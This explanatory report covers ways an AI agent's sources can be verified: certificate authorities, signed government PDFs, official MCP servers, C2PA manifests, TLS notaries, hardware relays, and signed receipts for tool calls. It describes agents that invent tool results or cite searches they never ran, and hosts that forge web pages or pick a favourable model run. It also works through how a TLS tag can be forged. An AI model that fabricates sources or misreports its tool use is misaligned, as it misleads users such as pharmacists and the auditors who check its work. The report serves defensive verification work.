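The strength of an institutional gate depends on the quality of its review. Publication on DailyMed would be a weak gate, for example, because it involves no such review. The draft is also inconsistent about whether a gate is enough for WAL-3. Its description of the level requires non-interference or tracking of origin, but its list of remedies also accepts a gate.

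### Genuine signatures on bad data

Bondar treats false data from a registered source as out of scope because it concerns "source quality, not provenance". The limitations also include collusion between an authority and a source, errors in the agent's reasoning, and domain mismatch, where a source answers a question outside the field in which it has standing. This last omission is serious for the pharmacist. An agent might answer the question about gabapentin using an allegation in a lawsuit, retrieved from certified court records. The certificate would be valid, but a court filing has no standing on drug safety. A person or another program would still have to check that the source's field matches the question.

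The scheme does not fully solve the draft's opening example either, in which a response from a trusted data service began as a retracted study and passed through several layers of interpretation. The certificates would help with the layers, since an unregistered program that rewrote the study would contribute no warrant, but not with the retraction. PubMed is a certified source in Bondar's sample hierarchy, and its signature would cover the record of a retracted study like any other.

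A signed record could still be useful afterwards. If it contained a retraction notice, an auditor could show that the agent had received the notice and ignored it. If it did not, the timestamped record would show what PubMed was returning that day. But at the moment of delivery, Bondar's rule gives every valid response the full standing that its source has in its field, so a retracted study and a sound one receive the same credit. In their first paper, Romanchuk and Bondar had objected to giving claims credit for the channel through which they arrive. Bondar's rule gives claims credit for the institution that supplies them, which is a better guide but still does not take account of what the claims say.

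### Who appoints the authorities

Control of a web address can be checked technically, but a warrant authority would have to decide whether an institution deserves belief in some field. Bondar suggests that a consortium or standards body should run the root authority, but does not specify who would belong to it. An authority may revoke a source's certificate because a key was stolen, because the source misrepresented where its data comes from, or simply by the authority's own "determination", and the draft includes no appeal.

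Data without a valid certificate has zero warrant, and the layer rejects queries to unregistered sources. An agent that followed these rules strictly could not read a correct article on a small research group's website if the group had never paid for an audit. The rules would protect the pharmacist from imitation label sites, but whoever ran the registry would decide what the agent could read.

Bondar's initial list has ten fields, among them pharmacology, court records, weather and financial filings. In most of these, some institution already has a recognized official role, so choosing whom to certify may cause little argument. But the list also includes maps and other geographic data, and two national mapping agencies with equally sound legal mandates can draw the same disputed border in different places. Certifying both would give the AI agent two validly signed maps that conflict, while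 certifying only one would mean taking a side in a territorial dispute. This choice is political, and cryptography can only be used to record who made it. Medicine has a milder version of the same problem, because regulators in different countries can approve different wording for the same drug.

Web certificate authorities have failed even at their simpler task. In 2011, intruders breached DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and an affiliate of another authority, Comodo, and both breaches led to fraudulent certificates (Tschofenig and Lear, 2013, *Evolving the Web Public Key Infrastructure*). A breach of Bondar's health authority could similarly give a false label service a valid certificate in the FDA's name, and every agent that trusted the root would accept it.

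The draft includes some safeguards against this danger. Each domain authority can certify sources only within its own fields, so a breach of the weather authority would not produce false drug labels. The root must also publish a transparency log of the domain authorities it certifies. But Bondar does not explicitly require domain authorities to log the sources they certify, and a false FDA service would be one of those sources. A public log of them would give the FDA a chance to notice the impostor.

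The web has another safeguard that the draft lacks. *DNS Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) Resource Record* (Hallam-Baker, Stradling and Laurie, 2010) proposed letting the owner of a web address publish which authorities may issue certificates for it. FDA could likewise name the one authority allowed to issue warrant certificates for its data. Such a notice reduces mistakes by honest authorities but does little against an intruder who controls an authority and ignores the notice.

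When a certificate authority wrongly issues a certificate for the FDA's web address, the FDA can prove the error because it controls the address. Nobody can similarly prove that an authority was wrong to certify a weak institution as authoritative or to reject a good one. Auditors can apply published criteria, but someone has to choose those criteria.

A protocol can avoid this question by certifying only who authorised a claim. *Agentic Reasoning Protocol (ARP)* (Deforth, 2026), another individual draft, ties a signed file of claims to the web address where it appears. The owner of the address publishes a record in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses, and an agent uses that record to check the file. The check takes one directory lookup and one signature check, with no certificate authority. It shows that the owner of the address authorised the claims, but the verifier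 must still decide whether that owner has any authority on the subject.

For FDA, the web address may be enough, because a pharmacist who knows it doesn't need a consortium to confirm that FDA regulates American drugs. A warrant authority would add more for an unfamiliar source, such as a foreign regulator or a specialist database, but the pharmacist would also be least able to tell whether the authority had judged such a source well.

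## What do official publishers already offer for an agent to check?

Some official publishers already supply evidence that software can check, without needing a new authority to certify them. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) signs the PDF files on GovInfo, its free website for federal laws, regulations and congressional documents. Suppose the pharmacist asks an agent whether a patient can refill an oxycodone prescription. Federal law forbids refills for oxycodone's class of drugs, and the agent could fetch the signed PDF of that provision as its source.

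### Signed legal texts

GPO signs its PDFs in the name of the Superintendent of Documents, the official in charge of distributing federal publications. To check a file, a program does three things:

1. It computes the hash of the signed part of the file and uses the public key in GPO's certificate to test whether the signature matches.
2. It follows the chain of certificates from GPO's up to an authority it already trusts, and checks each one. GPO says that users must be online for this step.
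3. It looks for changes that somebody made after GPO signed. Adobe's PDF software shows a yellow warning icon if it finds any, and can display the version that GPO signed.

A valid result shows that the file came from GPO and, in the words of the signature's stated reason, "has not been altered since it was disseminated by GPO". It does not show that the law is still in force. According to GPO's *Digital Content Solutions*, GPO also signs PDFs that other agencies send it. The signature on such a file does not show that the agency's facts are correct.

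GPO wrote its instructions for people using Adobe Acrobat or Reader, and it warns that a browser may not check the signature at all. An agent can check the signature without Adobe's software, because PDF signatures follow a published standard and free software libraries can read them. But a developer has to build in the check and make it run before the agent's software extracts the text.

Each signed PDF displays an eagle with the words "Authenticated U.S. Government Information". A model that reads images could easily take this seal as proof, but it can't replace the signature because it also appears on unsigned copies. For example, GPO advises people who want to annotate a signed file to print it to a new PDF, which still displays the eagle but has no signature.

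Saving or emailing a signed PDF doesn't invalidate the signature, so an agent could get the file from an unofficial website and still prove where it came from. Copied text loses the signature, so an agent that quotes one sentence to the pharmacist should keep the whole PDF. Another program could then verify the file and search it for the sentence. These checks would take little computing, and they would establish authenticity and, for a verbatim quotation, most of what is needed to show support.

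The signature is part of the PDF, so an agent that reads the same law as XML, which is easier for software to process, doesn't get one. GPO's policy also requires checksums, hashes that detect changes, across its online system. A checksum helps an agent only if it comes from GPO by a trustworthy route.

GovInfo also has an outside certification. According to GPO's *GovInfo Earns New Certification For Digital Trustworthiness*, auditors evaluated it on 109 criteria covering governance, the handling of digital files and security. This certification is narrower than the judgment Bondar's authorities would make, since it covers how well GPO looks after documents, not whether their contents are credible.

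### Government data servers for agents

On 22 January 2026 GPO announced a public preview of an MCP server, which lets agents search GovInfo and retrieve documents from it. GPO's Mark Caudill said that the office wanted to meet demand for data that AI can use without having to pick the "best" agent, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap*. Several other public bodies have done something similar:

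- Latvia's statistics office runs three servers on government infrastructure, as the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *MCP Servers* explains. They cover general statistics, foreign trade and job vacancies.
- India's National Statistics Office released a beta server on 6 February 2026 with seven statistical products, including the consumer price index (Business Today's *National Statistics Office unveils MCP to plug official data directly into AI* (2026) describes the launch).
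- France's open data portal has a server that searches and analyses its datasets. The portal's own guide, data.gouv.fr's *Intelligence artificielle*, tells users how to connect a chatbot to it.
- The US Census Bureau has put its server on the code-sharing site GitHub, with instructions for users to set it up with their own models, according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*.

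These servers can make answers much more accurate. FedScoop reports on a pilot in which fellows of the U.S. Digital Corps, a federal technology programme, used data on government spending and local health. ChatGPT and Gemini at first answered 0% of the spending questions and 2.1% of the health questions correctly. With MCP servers, accuracy rose to 95% across both datasets. In a demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4 could not find the share of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, who slept too little in 2018. Once it had the server, it immediately gave the figure with a confidence interval. But a user who sees a single answer can't tell whether it is one of the 5% that are wrong.

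Neither the Latvian bureau's page nor GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* mentions signatures on responses. Without signatures, an agent can't later prove to a third party what these servers returned. For GovInfo, the agent can solve this by finding the law through the server and then downloading the signed PDF.

GPO promises that its server will give the same response to any model that makes the same request. A verifier who knows the exact request can therefore repeat it automatically and compare the results, even when checking copied text. This stops working once GPO updates the record. A match also doesn't prove that the agent retrieved the text from GPO, since it may have got the same text elsewhere.

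Official servers can also contain data from outside the government. Latvia's vacancy data, for example, comes from four job portals, so the statistics office can vouch for how it compiled the figures but not for every advertisement.

### Official servers and unofficial wrappers

Luke Keller, the Census Bureau's chief innovation officer, said at an event covered by FedScoop that "a lot of our data reaches the public through indirect sources". Agents have added more indirect sources. One kind is a wrapper, a server that someone else has built around an official data service, and its name often doesn't make clear who runs it. *GovInfo API MCP Server*, a page in Glama's directory of MCP servers, describes one developer's wrapper. The developer states that it is not the government's and links to GPO's server. Pipeworx's *mcp-govinfo* is also labeled independent and unofficial. PyPI's *Statistics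 Canada MCP Server* describes a project that has the agency's name in its title but includes a warning to verify important figures against official sources.

Vinkius' *GovInfo (GPO Legislative Docs) MCP Server* offers documents "directly from the GPO", but it runs on infrastructure managed by Vinkius, a commercial provider. Vinkius also advertises "signed audit chains". These could show what passed through Vinkius's system, but they can't show that GPO sent the text, because GPO didn't sign them.

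The safest way to find an official server is to follow the link from the publisher's own website. GPO and the Latvian bureau both announce their servers this way. For France, data.code.gouv.fr's *datagouv-mcp*, an entry in a government register of public code, describes the project as the official server. Developers can then add the address to a list of approved servers and have the agent's software refuse all others.

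The link has to come from a page that the publisher itself wrote. *Luxembourg MCP* (data.public.lu, 2026) is listed on Luxembourg's official data portal, but the portal lets outsiders list their own uses of public data, and according to its entry, the project has no affiliation with the government. The server does attach the address of the official source to every response.

Official code isn't enough either, because a host that runs its own copy of the Census Bureau's server can change the code before the agent uses it, and the pharmacist would see no difference.

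### The Open Knowledge Foundation's pilot

The non-profit Open Knowledge Foundation created CKAN, the software behind many national data portals. In 2026 it began pilots with the governments of Brazil and Uruguay to connect AI models to such portals through MCP. According to the foundation's *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data*, people should be able to ask a question in ordinary language and trace the answer to the dataset behind it.

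An answer with such a trace would be better than one with no source, but how much a user can check depends on what the trace contains.

Suppose somebody asks how many clinics opened in one Brazilian state last year, and the agent counts the matching rows of a table and answers 214. That number may not appear anywhere in the dataset, and a link to the table wouldn't show which rows the agent counted. If the agent's software also saved the query and a hash of the file, another program could repeat the count exactly. But if the query used registration dates instead of opening dates, repeating it would give the same wrong number, and a person would have to notice the mistake.

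The foundation planned to demonstrate the prototype on a new dataset at a webinar on 16 September 2026. Its invitation, the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Registration form* (2026), says that the integration is meant "to ensure that AI-generated answers are accurate, transparent and verifiable" and that partners would present next steps "based on pilot results". Neither the invitation nor the project page gives measured results, so the claim about accuracy has little basis yet. The project page also doesn't mention signatures. A host that controls both the agent and the connection to the portal can still alter the data or the link.

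### Signed histories for files

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history, called a manifest, to a file. The manifest can record who signed the file, what was done to it, and which earlier files went into it. The standard is best known for its use with news photographs and video, but a publisher could also sign an article or a drug label.

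The signer computes a hash of the file, includes it in the manifest and signs the result. Since the manifest usually sits inside the file, the hash has to leave out the space it occupies:

hash = H(all bytes of the file except the excluded range)

In one example from C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the hash leaves out 4,213 bytes of the file, starting at byte 9,960. A checker hashes the remaining bytes, compares the result with the hash in the manifest, and verifies the signature and the signer's certificate. An agent can do all of this automatically with free tools. A valid manifest establishes authenticity if the verifier trusts the certificate, but the history it records is still the signer's own account.

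C2PA covers text less neatly than images. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* comes from a company that helped write the text rules, and lists three methods in version 2.4 of the standard:

- For a web page, the publisher puts the manifest, or a link to it, in the page's header, which readers don't see.
- For structured text such as source code, the publisher puts a marked block in a comment or at the top of the file.
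- For plain text, the publisher turns the manifest into invisible characters and adds them at the end.

The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally tell software which form of the preceding character to display. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a manifest of 4,213 bytes would add more than 4,000 invisible characters to a text that might itself be very short. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this breaks the Unicode standard's rules for these characters. They also suggest that European rules on labelling AI-generated content may have made the scheme seem urgent. If so, publishers may adopt it to mark what AI wrote rather than to authenticate the sources that AI reads.

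A publisher can avoid the invisible characters by keeping the manifest in a separate store, which C2PA recommends for formats that can't embed one. The checker then has to find the right manifest for the text.

### What a single paragraph loses

The invisible manifest survives if someone copies the whole text, including the invisible characters. But an agent usually needs only one paragraph. Software that extracts the paragraph from a web page drops the header, and with plain text the manifest stays at the end of the document. Even if the agent kept the manifest, the paragraph's hash would not match the hash of the whole document. To prove the quotation, the agent has to save the original file, as with GPO's PDFs.

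C2PA already lets people check pieces of a video separately, using a structure called a Merkle tree. The signer hashes each piece, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one hash is left. Anyone with one piece needs only a few of the other hashes to recompute the final one. A publisher could hash paragraphs the same way. For a document of 1,000 paragraphs, an agent would need to keep about ten extra hashes with each quotation, or 320 bytes with SHA-256.

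This would prove that the paragraph belongs to the signed document, but the next paragraph might contain an exception that changes its meaning. An agent that quotes a law's general rule and omits the exception would pass the check.

### Amendments and retractions

GPO's signature on an old law remains valid after Congress amends the law, because the signed file hasn't changed. The amendment is normally published as a new act in a separate file. An agent can automatically monitor GPO's RSS feeds, which announce new content, and its data service, which lists documents added or modified in a given period. But a notice of a new act does not necessarily identify the older provision it changes. For the question about refills, the agent would do better to consult the United States Code, which merges amendments into the existing law, check the date of the edition, and then search for later acts that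 affect the section.

Retracted papers pose the same problem, since a journal's signature would stay valid after the retraction. Revoking the certificate behind the signature could cast doubt on everything else the journal signed with the same key, so the agent has to look up the paper's current status separately. Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for research papers, distributes the Retraction Watch database as open data, so an agent can search it for a paper's identifier before citing the paper. The lookup is easy to automate, but it misses retractions that nobody has recorded yet.

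Each day, a publisher could also sign a short statement naming the current version of a document. The agent would keep the statement with its quotation, so an auditor could later confirm that the text was current on the day of the answer.

### When an official web address is enough

If a pharmacist types in GovInfo's address and reads a law there, a signature would add almost nothing, because the address and the padlock already show where the text came from. The U.S. Census Bureau displays the standard federal notice that an address ending in .gov belongs to an official U.S. government organisation and that a padlock means a secure connection.

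The same holds for people who run their own agent and have set it up to use only GPO's server. They know which address the software contacts, and they have no reason to deceive themselves. They should still check that the text is in force and that the model has read it correctly.

An address is weaker evidence when someone else made the connection. A colleague who receives a saved copy of the law by email did not see where it came from, but can still check GPO's signature on it. When a company runs the agent, the pharmacist sees an official address in the answer but has to trust the company that its software connected to that address.

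## How can an agent prove that a website really sent the data it quotes?

Few websites sign their pages the way GPO signs its PDFs. A standard for signed web pages exists, but few sites had adopted it, so Google planned to stop issuing the necessary certificates at the end of September 2026, according to Google Trust Services' *Signed HTTP Exchange issuance ending September 30, 2026* (2026). For a source such as DailyMed, evidence that the site sent the data has to come from the encrypted connection.

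### A forged page that passes the check

A host that visits a website holds the same TLS keys as the server, so it can attach a valid tag to a page that it wrote itself. As a simplified example, suppose the shared key is the pair 12 and 5, and the tag for a message *m* is the remainder when 12*m* + 5 is divided by 97. DailyMed sends message 31, which stands for an interaction table without gabapentin. Since 12 × 31 + 5 = 377, its tag is 86. The host wants to show the pharmacist message 58 instead, a table that includes gabapentin. It calculates 12 × 58 + 5 = 701, which leaves a remainder of 22, and saves message 58 with tag 22 as DailyMed's reply. If the host later hands over the record, including the key, the pharmacist's software repeats the calculation, gets 22 and accepts the forgery.

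Real connections use far longer keys and also encrypt the page. This doesn't help the pharmacist, because the host also has the encryption key and can encrypt the false page. In most connections, the server signs only the temporary public key it uses to agree on the shared keys. That signature proves that the server took part in a connection, but it doesn't cover the page, which arrives later.

An agent can prove that a website sent the data only if somebody or something other than the host takes part while the connection is open. That can be a notary or a program in trusted hardware, and neither requires changes to the website. TLSNotary, an open-source project that develops web proofs, compares a session run alone to a screenshot. Its *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) adds that no cryptography can supply the missing witness afterwards.

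### Splitting the key with a notary

In a web proof, the host and a notary each hold only part of the key during the connection. They share it through secure multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own input secret.

In the toy example, the host might hold the pair 7 and 1, and the notary 5 and 4. These add up to the real key, 12 and 5. The host can calculate its own part of the tag for message 58, 7 × 58 + 1, which leaves 19. To forge the valid tag, 22, it also needs the notary's part, 5 × 58 + 4, which leaves 3. Without the notary's numbers, it can only guess. One guess in 97 would succeed here, but real tags are usually 128 bits long, so a guess would almost never succeed.

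For the oxycodone label, the process would go like this:

1. The host and the notary prepare their joint calculations. In TLSNotary's version, the host uploads about 30 MB at this stage.
2. The host connects to DailyMed. It carries out the key agreement jointly with the notary, so each of them ends up with part of the keys.
3. The two encrypt the request together, and DailyMed replies as it would to any visitor. The notary helps to decrypt the reply, but only the host can read it.
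4. The host commits to the transcript by sending values that fix its content without revealing it, much as a hash does. It has to do this while the key is still split, because with the whole key it could still write a different reply.
5. The notary signs the commitment.
6. The host gives the pharmacist the paragraph on interactions, the notary's signature and the evidence of the server's identity. It can keep the rest of the transcript hidden.
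7. The pharmacist's software checks the signature, checks that the server's certificate belongs to DailyMed's address, and checks that the paragraph matches the commitment.

TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the little that the notary learns: the time of the session, the length of the requests and replies, the number of round trips and the encryption method. The notary does not see the page or the name of the website.

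Hiding parts of a transcript is useful when a request contains a password or a patient's name, but it also lets a host mislead. For example, a host could reveal a genuine paragraph about gabapentin and hide the line above it, which shows that the label belongs to another drug. A public label contains no secrets, so the pharmacist's software can require the whole page and the address the agent requested.

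### Who has to trust the notary

A host and a notary who cooperate hold the whole key between them, so they can forge anything. The pharmacist can avoid having to trust a third party by personally running the notary's part of the protocol on a computer that is online when the agent fetches the label. But the resulting proof convinces only that pharmacist, because an auditor checking it a week later can't rule out that the pharmacist and the host invented the session together.

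Anyone who was absent from the session has to trust that the notary was honest, so a proof from a notary run by the agent's own host would be worthless to the pharmacist. TLSNotary suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries, so that a dishonest host would have to corrupt a quorum of them. Each notary would need its own connection to the website, so the agent would have to fetch the label several times and get matching replies.

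Dividing the notary's role among several organisations, none of which could sign alone, would be more secure. Grigor and colleagues list this as one way to run a notary, but the TLSNotary project considers it not yet practical. Some other projects make notaries deposit money that they lose if they misbehave. This deters only notaries who expect to be caught, and a forged session looks exactly like a real one.

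### Letting the notary carry the traffic

The joint calculations are slow on a home connection. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (April 2026) presented a faster kind of web proof, in which the host keeps the whole key and the notary relays the encrypted traffic between the host and the website. The notary saves a copy of the traffic, which it can't read and the host can't change.

When the connection closes, the host proves three things in zero knowledge:

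- It knows the secret from which both sides derived the keys for this connection.
- Those keys correctly decrypt the messages that ended the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agreed on them.
- The server's tags on all the recorded data are valid under the same keys.

Without the first two checks, a dishonest host might look for a different key that turned the recorded data into another text.

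This mode assumes that the host can't redirect traffic between the notary and the website. The host has the whole key, so if it could redirect that traffic, it could insert a false reply with a valid tag. TLSNotary names two known ways to redirect traffic, tampering with the internet's directory of addresses and tampering with its routing. The split-key mode doesn't need this assumption, so TLSNotary recommends it for financial and legal evidence.

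TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compared the two modes on simulated connections, with a request of 1 KB and a reply of 2 KB. The times are averages of ten runs:

| Connection | Split key | Notary carries the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

Most of the difference comes from the 30 MB upload, which takes about 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second but only about one second at 1 gigabit. Companies usually run agents in data centres with fast connections, so they would gain less from the new mode than a person at home. Longer replies take more time in both modes. A 50 KB reply adds 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, though the host can avoid most of this by revealing the entire reply.

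Some websites block visitors from data centres to keep out bots. TLSNotary lists this as a drawback of the new mode, because the website sees the notary's address instead of the user's. An agent that already runs in a data centre has the same problem with the split-key mode.

### Relays in trusted hardware

With a hardware relay, the host sends its request to a small program inside a trusted execution environment. The program opens its own connection to DailyMed, checks the certificate, reads the reply, and uses a key that never leaves that environment to sign the request and reply together. The pharmacist's software checks this signature and the hardware maker's statement that the key belongs to the published program. The host can't forge a page because it never has the TLS keys.

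The relay reads everything that passes through it, including passwords. If somebody sees inside the protected area, as researchers have done with some chips, those secrets are exposed. A web proof uses mathematics alone to hide them from the notary. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend relays for public data and web proofs for anything secret. TLSNotary's own FAQ also calls a simpler intermediary "more economical" for public data. A relay would suit the oxycodone label, which is public.

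In 2026, Peer, a commercial service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, made this tradeoff. It had verified payments with a web proof in which a notary carried the traffic. Moving verification to Amazon's Nitro hardware cut the time from about 30 seconds to under one, according to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026). TLSNotary acknowledges that it is not neutral and that the 30-second figure came from an older implementation.

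Payment records are now harder to forge. Peer alone used to hold the signing key, so a single compromised operator could have approved a payment that never happened. A forger would now have to compromise Amazon's keys or hardware. But the user's login token, which used to go only to the payment website, is now decrypted on hardware that Peer rents. Peer says the token stays in memory for about a second and nothing is stored.

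A relay's attestation contains a hash of its program, but outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the program is trustworthy. To check, they need the source code and a way to build exactly the same program from it. Peer had promised to publish its code but had not done so when TLSNotary wrote in June. The two methods can also be combined by running a notary inside trusted hardware, where it still sees only encrypted data and its operator can't easily make it sign a false session.

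### From a forum post to a beta release

Dan Smidt first described the idea behind TLSNotary on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013. At the time, buyers could not trade bitcoins without a middleman (TLSNotary, 2025). The original method stopped working with TLS 1.2. In 2016 Fan Zhang and colleagues published Town Crier, a hardware relay that supplied web data to programs on a blockchain. In 2019 the paper DECO described a way to split the key in newer versions of TLS.

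Even when the mathematics is sound, a software bug can make the proofs unreliable. In July 2023 somebody found a flaw in PageSigner, an older program based on TLSNotary's early protocol, that let users create arbitrary proofs. The TLSNotary project now warns against trusting any proof made with PageSigner.

TLSNotary's software is still young. The project announced its first beta release on 14 November 2026 and said the software was already in use in "real-world deployments". PSE's *TLSNotary*, a roadmap from the Ethereum Foundation team behind the project, had scheduled version 1.0 for the second half of the year. According to TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)*, the project has shut down its public notary and removed the notary server from its code, so a developer who wants an independent notary has to find one or set one up.

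TLSNotary works only with TLS 1.2, and its roadmap lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused. Most websites still accept TLS 1.2, but the agent could not get a proof from a site that has dropped it. Quantum computers pose a more distant problem. According to IPTF, a privacy group at the Ethereum Foundation, nobody has yet worked out how to run a quantum-resistant key agreement inside the joint calculation.

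### What the proofs cost an agent

VET, the system that Grigor and colleagues built at Oxford, applies both methods to AI agents. It covers the agent's calls to its model as well as to websites, because a host can alter a model's reply as easily as it can alter a drug label. Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and the kind of proof to expect from each. A verifier checks each proof's signature, that the host built the request and extracted the reply by the declared rules, and that the result matches what the agent reported.

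This also addresses a gap in Bondar's scheme, where a host could obtain a certified label and then give the model different text. With VET, a verifier can compare the label in the relay's proof with the text in the request to the model, if the host reveals that part of the request. A match shows that the model received the label, though not that the label influenced its answer.

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay on ordinary Google Cloud machines with four virtual processors. They tried three notaries:

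- TLSNotary's public notary, since shut down, which accepted 4 KB of outgoing and 16 KB of incoming data per session;
- their own notary, with a limit of 64 KB in each direction;
- an identical notary inside Intel's trusted hardware.

They sent requests of 500 bytes to five models and received replies of about 1 KB. The multiples in the table are relative to a direct call:

| Model | Direct call | Hardware relay | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
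|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s (1.05×) | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s (1.09×) | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s (1.02×) | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s (1.00×) | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s (1.18×) | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

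The relay increased response time by up to about 20%, and the web proof increased it by roughly 15 to 80% on the first message. By the 32nd message, the web proof took about two to eight times as long as a direct call. The delay grows because an agent resends the whole conversation with each message, and the notary has more to prepare when there is more text. The size of the model hardly matters. The Ministral models have the worst multiples because they reply in under a second, so little of the preparation can happen while the model is replying.

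For long conversations, VET opens a new connection for each message and prepares the next, larger one while the model is still answering. This reduced the initial preparation to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages. A simpler design, which prepares one large connection for the whole session, took 9.8 seconds to prepare for six messages and could not handle more. Grigor and colleagues suggest that agents could also summarise older parts of a conversation to keep the text short.

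The paper's abstract describes the overhead as "typically under 3×", which is fair for early messages and for the average over a long conversation with a slower model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, messages averaged 4.2 seconds over 32 rounds, about 2.3 times as long as a direct call. But by the 32nd message, the overhead exceeded 3× for four of the five models. If the delay rises steadily, messages with the two Ministral models would take between four and five times as long as direct calls on average.

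The first-message times seem to understate the delay by leaving out the initial preparation, since the paper elsewhere gives 2.93 seconds for a single notarised call to Ministral 8B, more than three times as long as the direct call. The multiples for the 32nd message, however, may be somewhat too high, because their baseline is a direct call with a short, fresh prompt. A direct call with 31 earlier messages attached would probably be slower.

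The notaries were also only 4 to 10 milliseconds away from the agent. A host with a slow or distant connection would wait much longer, as TLSNotary's figures for cable show. A full opioid label may well be longer than 64 KB, and neither of the researchers' own notaries could have handled one that long in a single session.

Running the notary inside trusted hardware lengthened a 32-message conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5 by only about 12%, from 136 seconds to 152.

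Grigor and colleagues also built VeriTrade, an agent that makes periodic trading decisions and publishes proofs with each trade. It gets prices from CoinGecko and forecasts from the betting site Polymarket through a hardware relay, and Claude Haiku 4.5 decides what to buy or sell. Over 20 runs of each version, a decision took an average of 4.20 seconds when the researchers also used a relay for the model and 5.80 seconds when they used a web proof for it. They chose the web proof because the calls to the model contain a secret access key and perhaps private instructions. The extra 1.6 seconds matters little to an agent that trades occasionally, and a pharmacist could probably tolerate it as well.

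### Old proofs and favourable runs

An attacker can defeat a chain of proofs by defeating any one of them. If the pharmacist's agent fetched the label through a relay and used a web proof for the model, breaking the relay's hardware or bribing the notary would be enough. VET assumes that neither happens. It also assumes that every website and model service behaves as it should, so a proof that DailyMed sent an outdated label would still be valid.

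VET doesn't guarantee freshness either. A host could fetch the label today, keep the proof, and present it next year after the label has changed. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding trustworthy timestamps or public random numbers that nobody could have known earlier. A notary could record the time of the session in what it signs, and the pharmacist's software could then reject any proof older than a day.

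Stopping a host from choosing among genuine runs is harder. A model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the host asks about gabapentin ten times, and nine answers advise caution while one says that the combination is safe. The host can delete the nine and show the pharmacist the tenth, with valid proofs for every step. A timestamp would not reveal this, because all ten runs could take place within a few minutes. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it for future work. The pharmacist would need a record of every run, kept where the host could not edit it.

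### A proof without a witness

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to work without a notary. The system ties an agent to its owner and to a fixed program. It uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. Each proof also checks the previous one, so a host can't reorder the steps of a conversation or leave one out of the middle.

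For data from a website, the host records the TLS session and feeds the record and the session keys into the virtual machine as private inputs. The program inside then checks four things:

- The server's certificate is valid and matches the website's name.
- The keys follow correctly from the opening exchange.
- The reply decrypts with those keys and has a valid tag.
- The hash of the decrypted reply matches the hash that the host has published.

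The host can forge the record without breaking TLS because it already has the keys, although Lin and colleagues conclude that no attacker could. It can make a genuine connection to DailyMed, discard the reply, write a false page, encrypt it and compute a valid tag, just as in the toy example. It then publishes the hash of the false page. All four checks succeed, and the virtual machine produces a valid proof that DailyMed sent the false page.

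The paper argues that a substituted page would not match the hash and an altered page would not match the tag. This works against an outsider who lacks the keys or somebody who changes the page after the host has published its hash. It doesn't work against the host, even though Lin and colleagues explicitly include attackers who control the computer running the agent in their threat model. TLSNotary's FAQ rejects the approach in general, because zero-knowledge proofs alone can't stop a client with full control of the keys from forging replies.

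Binding Agent ID also allows an older, RSA-based form of key agreement in which the server signs nothing during the connection. This can make the forgery even easier, because a host could take DailyMed's public certificate and invent the entire session without contacting the website.

The system's check on the owner has a similar weakness. It proves that a new image of the owner's face resembles a stored one, but the host supplies both as private inputs. A host with access to the stored data could submit it twice, and the virtual machine would confirm a perfect match even though no camera had taken a new image.

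The proofs are also slow to make. On a laptop-class Apple M1 chip, proving each turn of a conversation took 38 to 40 seconds, although checking the proof took less than a tenth of a second. The paper does not time the TLS check separately. It predicts that proofs will stay between 150 and 250 KB however long the conversation lasts, but the measured proofs grew by about 250 KB per turn and reached 1,236 KB at the third turn.

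Lin and colleagues could repair the TLS check by adding a notary that holds part of the key or keeps its own copy of the encrypted traffic. Their virtual machine could then prove what the agent's program did with a page the notary had witnessed, but the pharmacist would again have to trust the notary.

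## Can signed records of tool calls expose invented sources?

A receipt is a signed record of one tool call. It takes milliseconds and needs only the agent's own software, while a web proof needs a notary and usually takes seconds. A receipt proves less than a web proof, but it can expose an agent that cites a search it never ran.

The software that carries out a model's tool calls can log what it sent and what came back. The simplest check compares the answer with this log, without cryptography. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a run as fabricated if the log contains no tool output but the final answer still asserts an action or result from a tool. The rule excludes refusals and statements of intent. It can't catch an agent that ran a search and misreported the result. Also, anyone with access to an unsigned log can edit it.

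Basu's prototype, NabaOS, signs each record and also compares its contents with the answer. For every call, the software creates a receipt with these fields:

- a unique identifier and the name of the tool;
- a hash of the input and a hash of the raw output;
- the number of results;
- a few facts taken from the output by fixed rules, such as names, dates or prices;
- the time and duration of the call;
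- a shared-key code.

The paper's sample receipt computes the code like this, where | joins the fields:

code = HMAC(key, identifier | tool | H(input) | H(output) | time)

The formula for the code leaves out the number of results, although Basu states that changing this number would invalidate the code. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change the number from 3 to 5, and the code would still match. The model doesn't have that access, and a developer could easily add the number to the formula.

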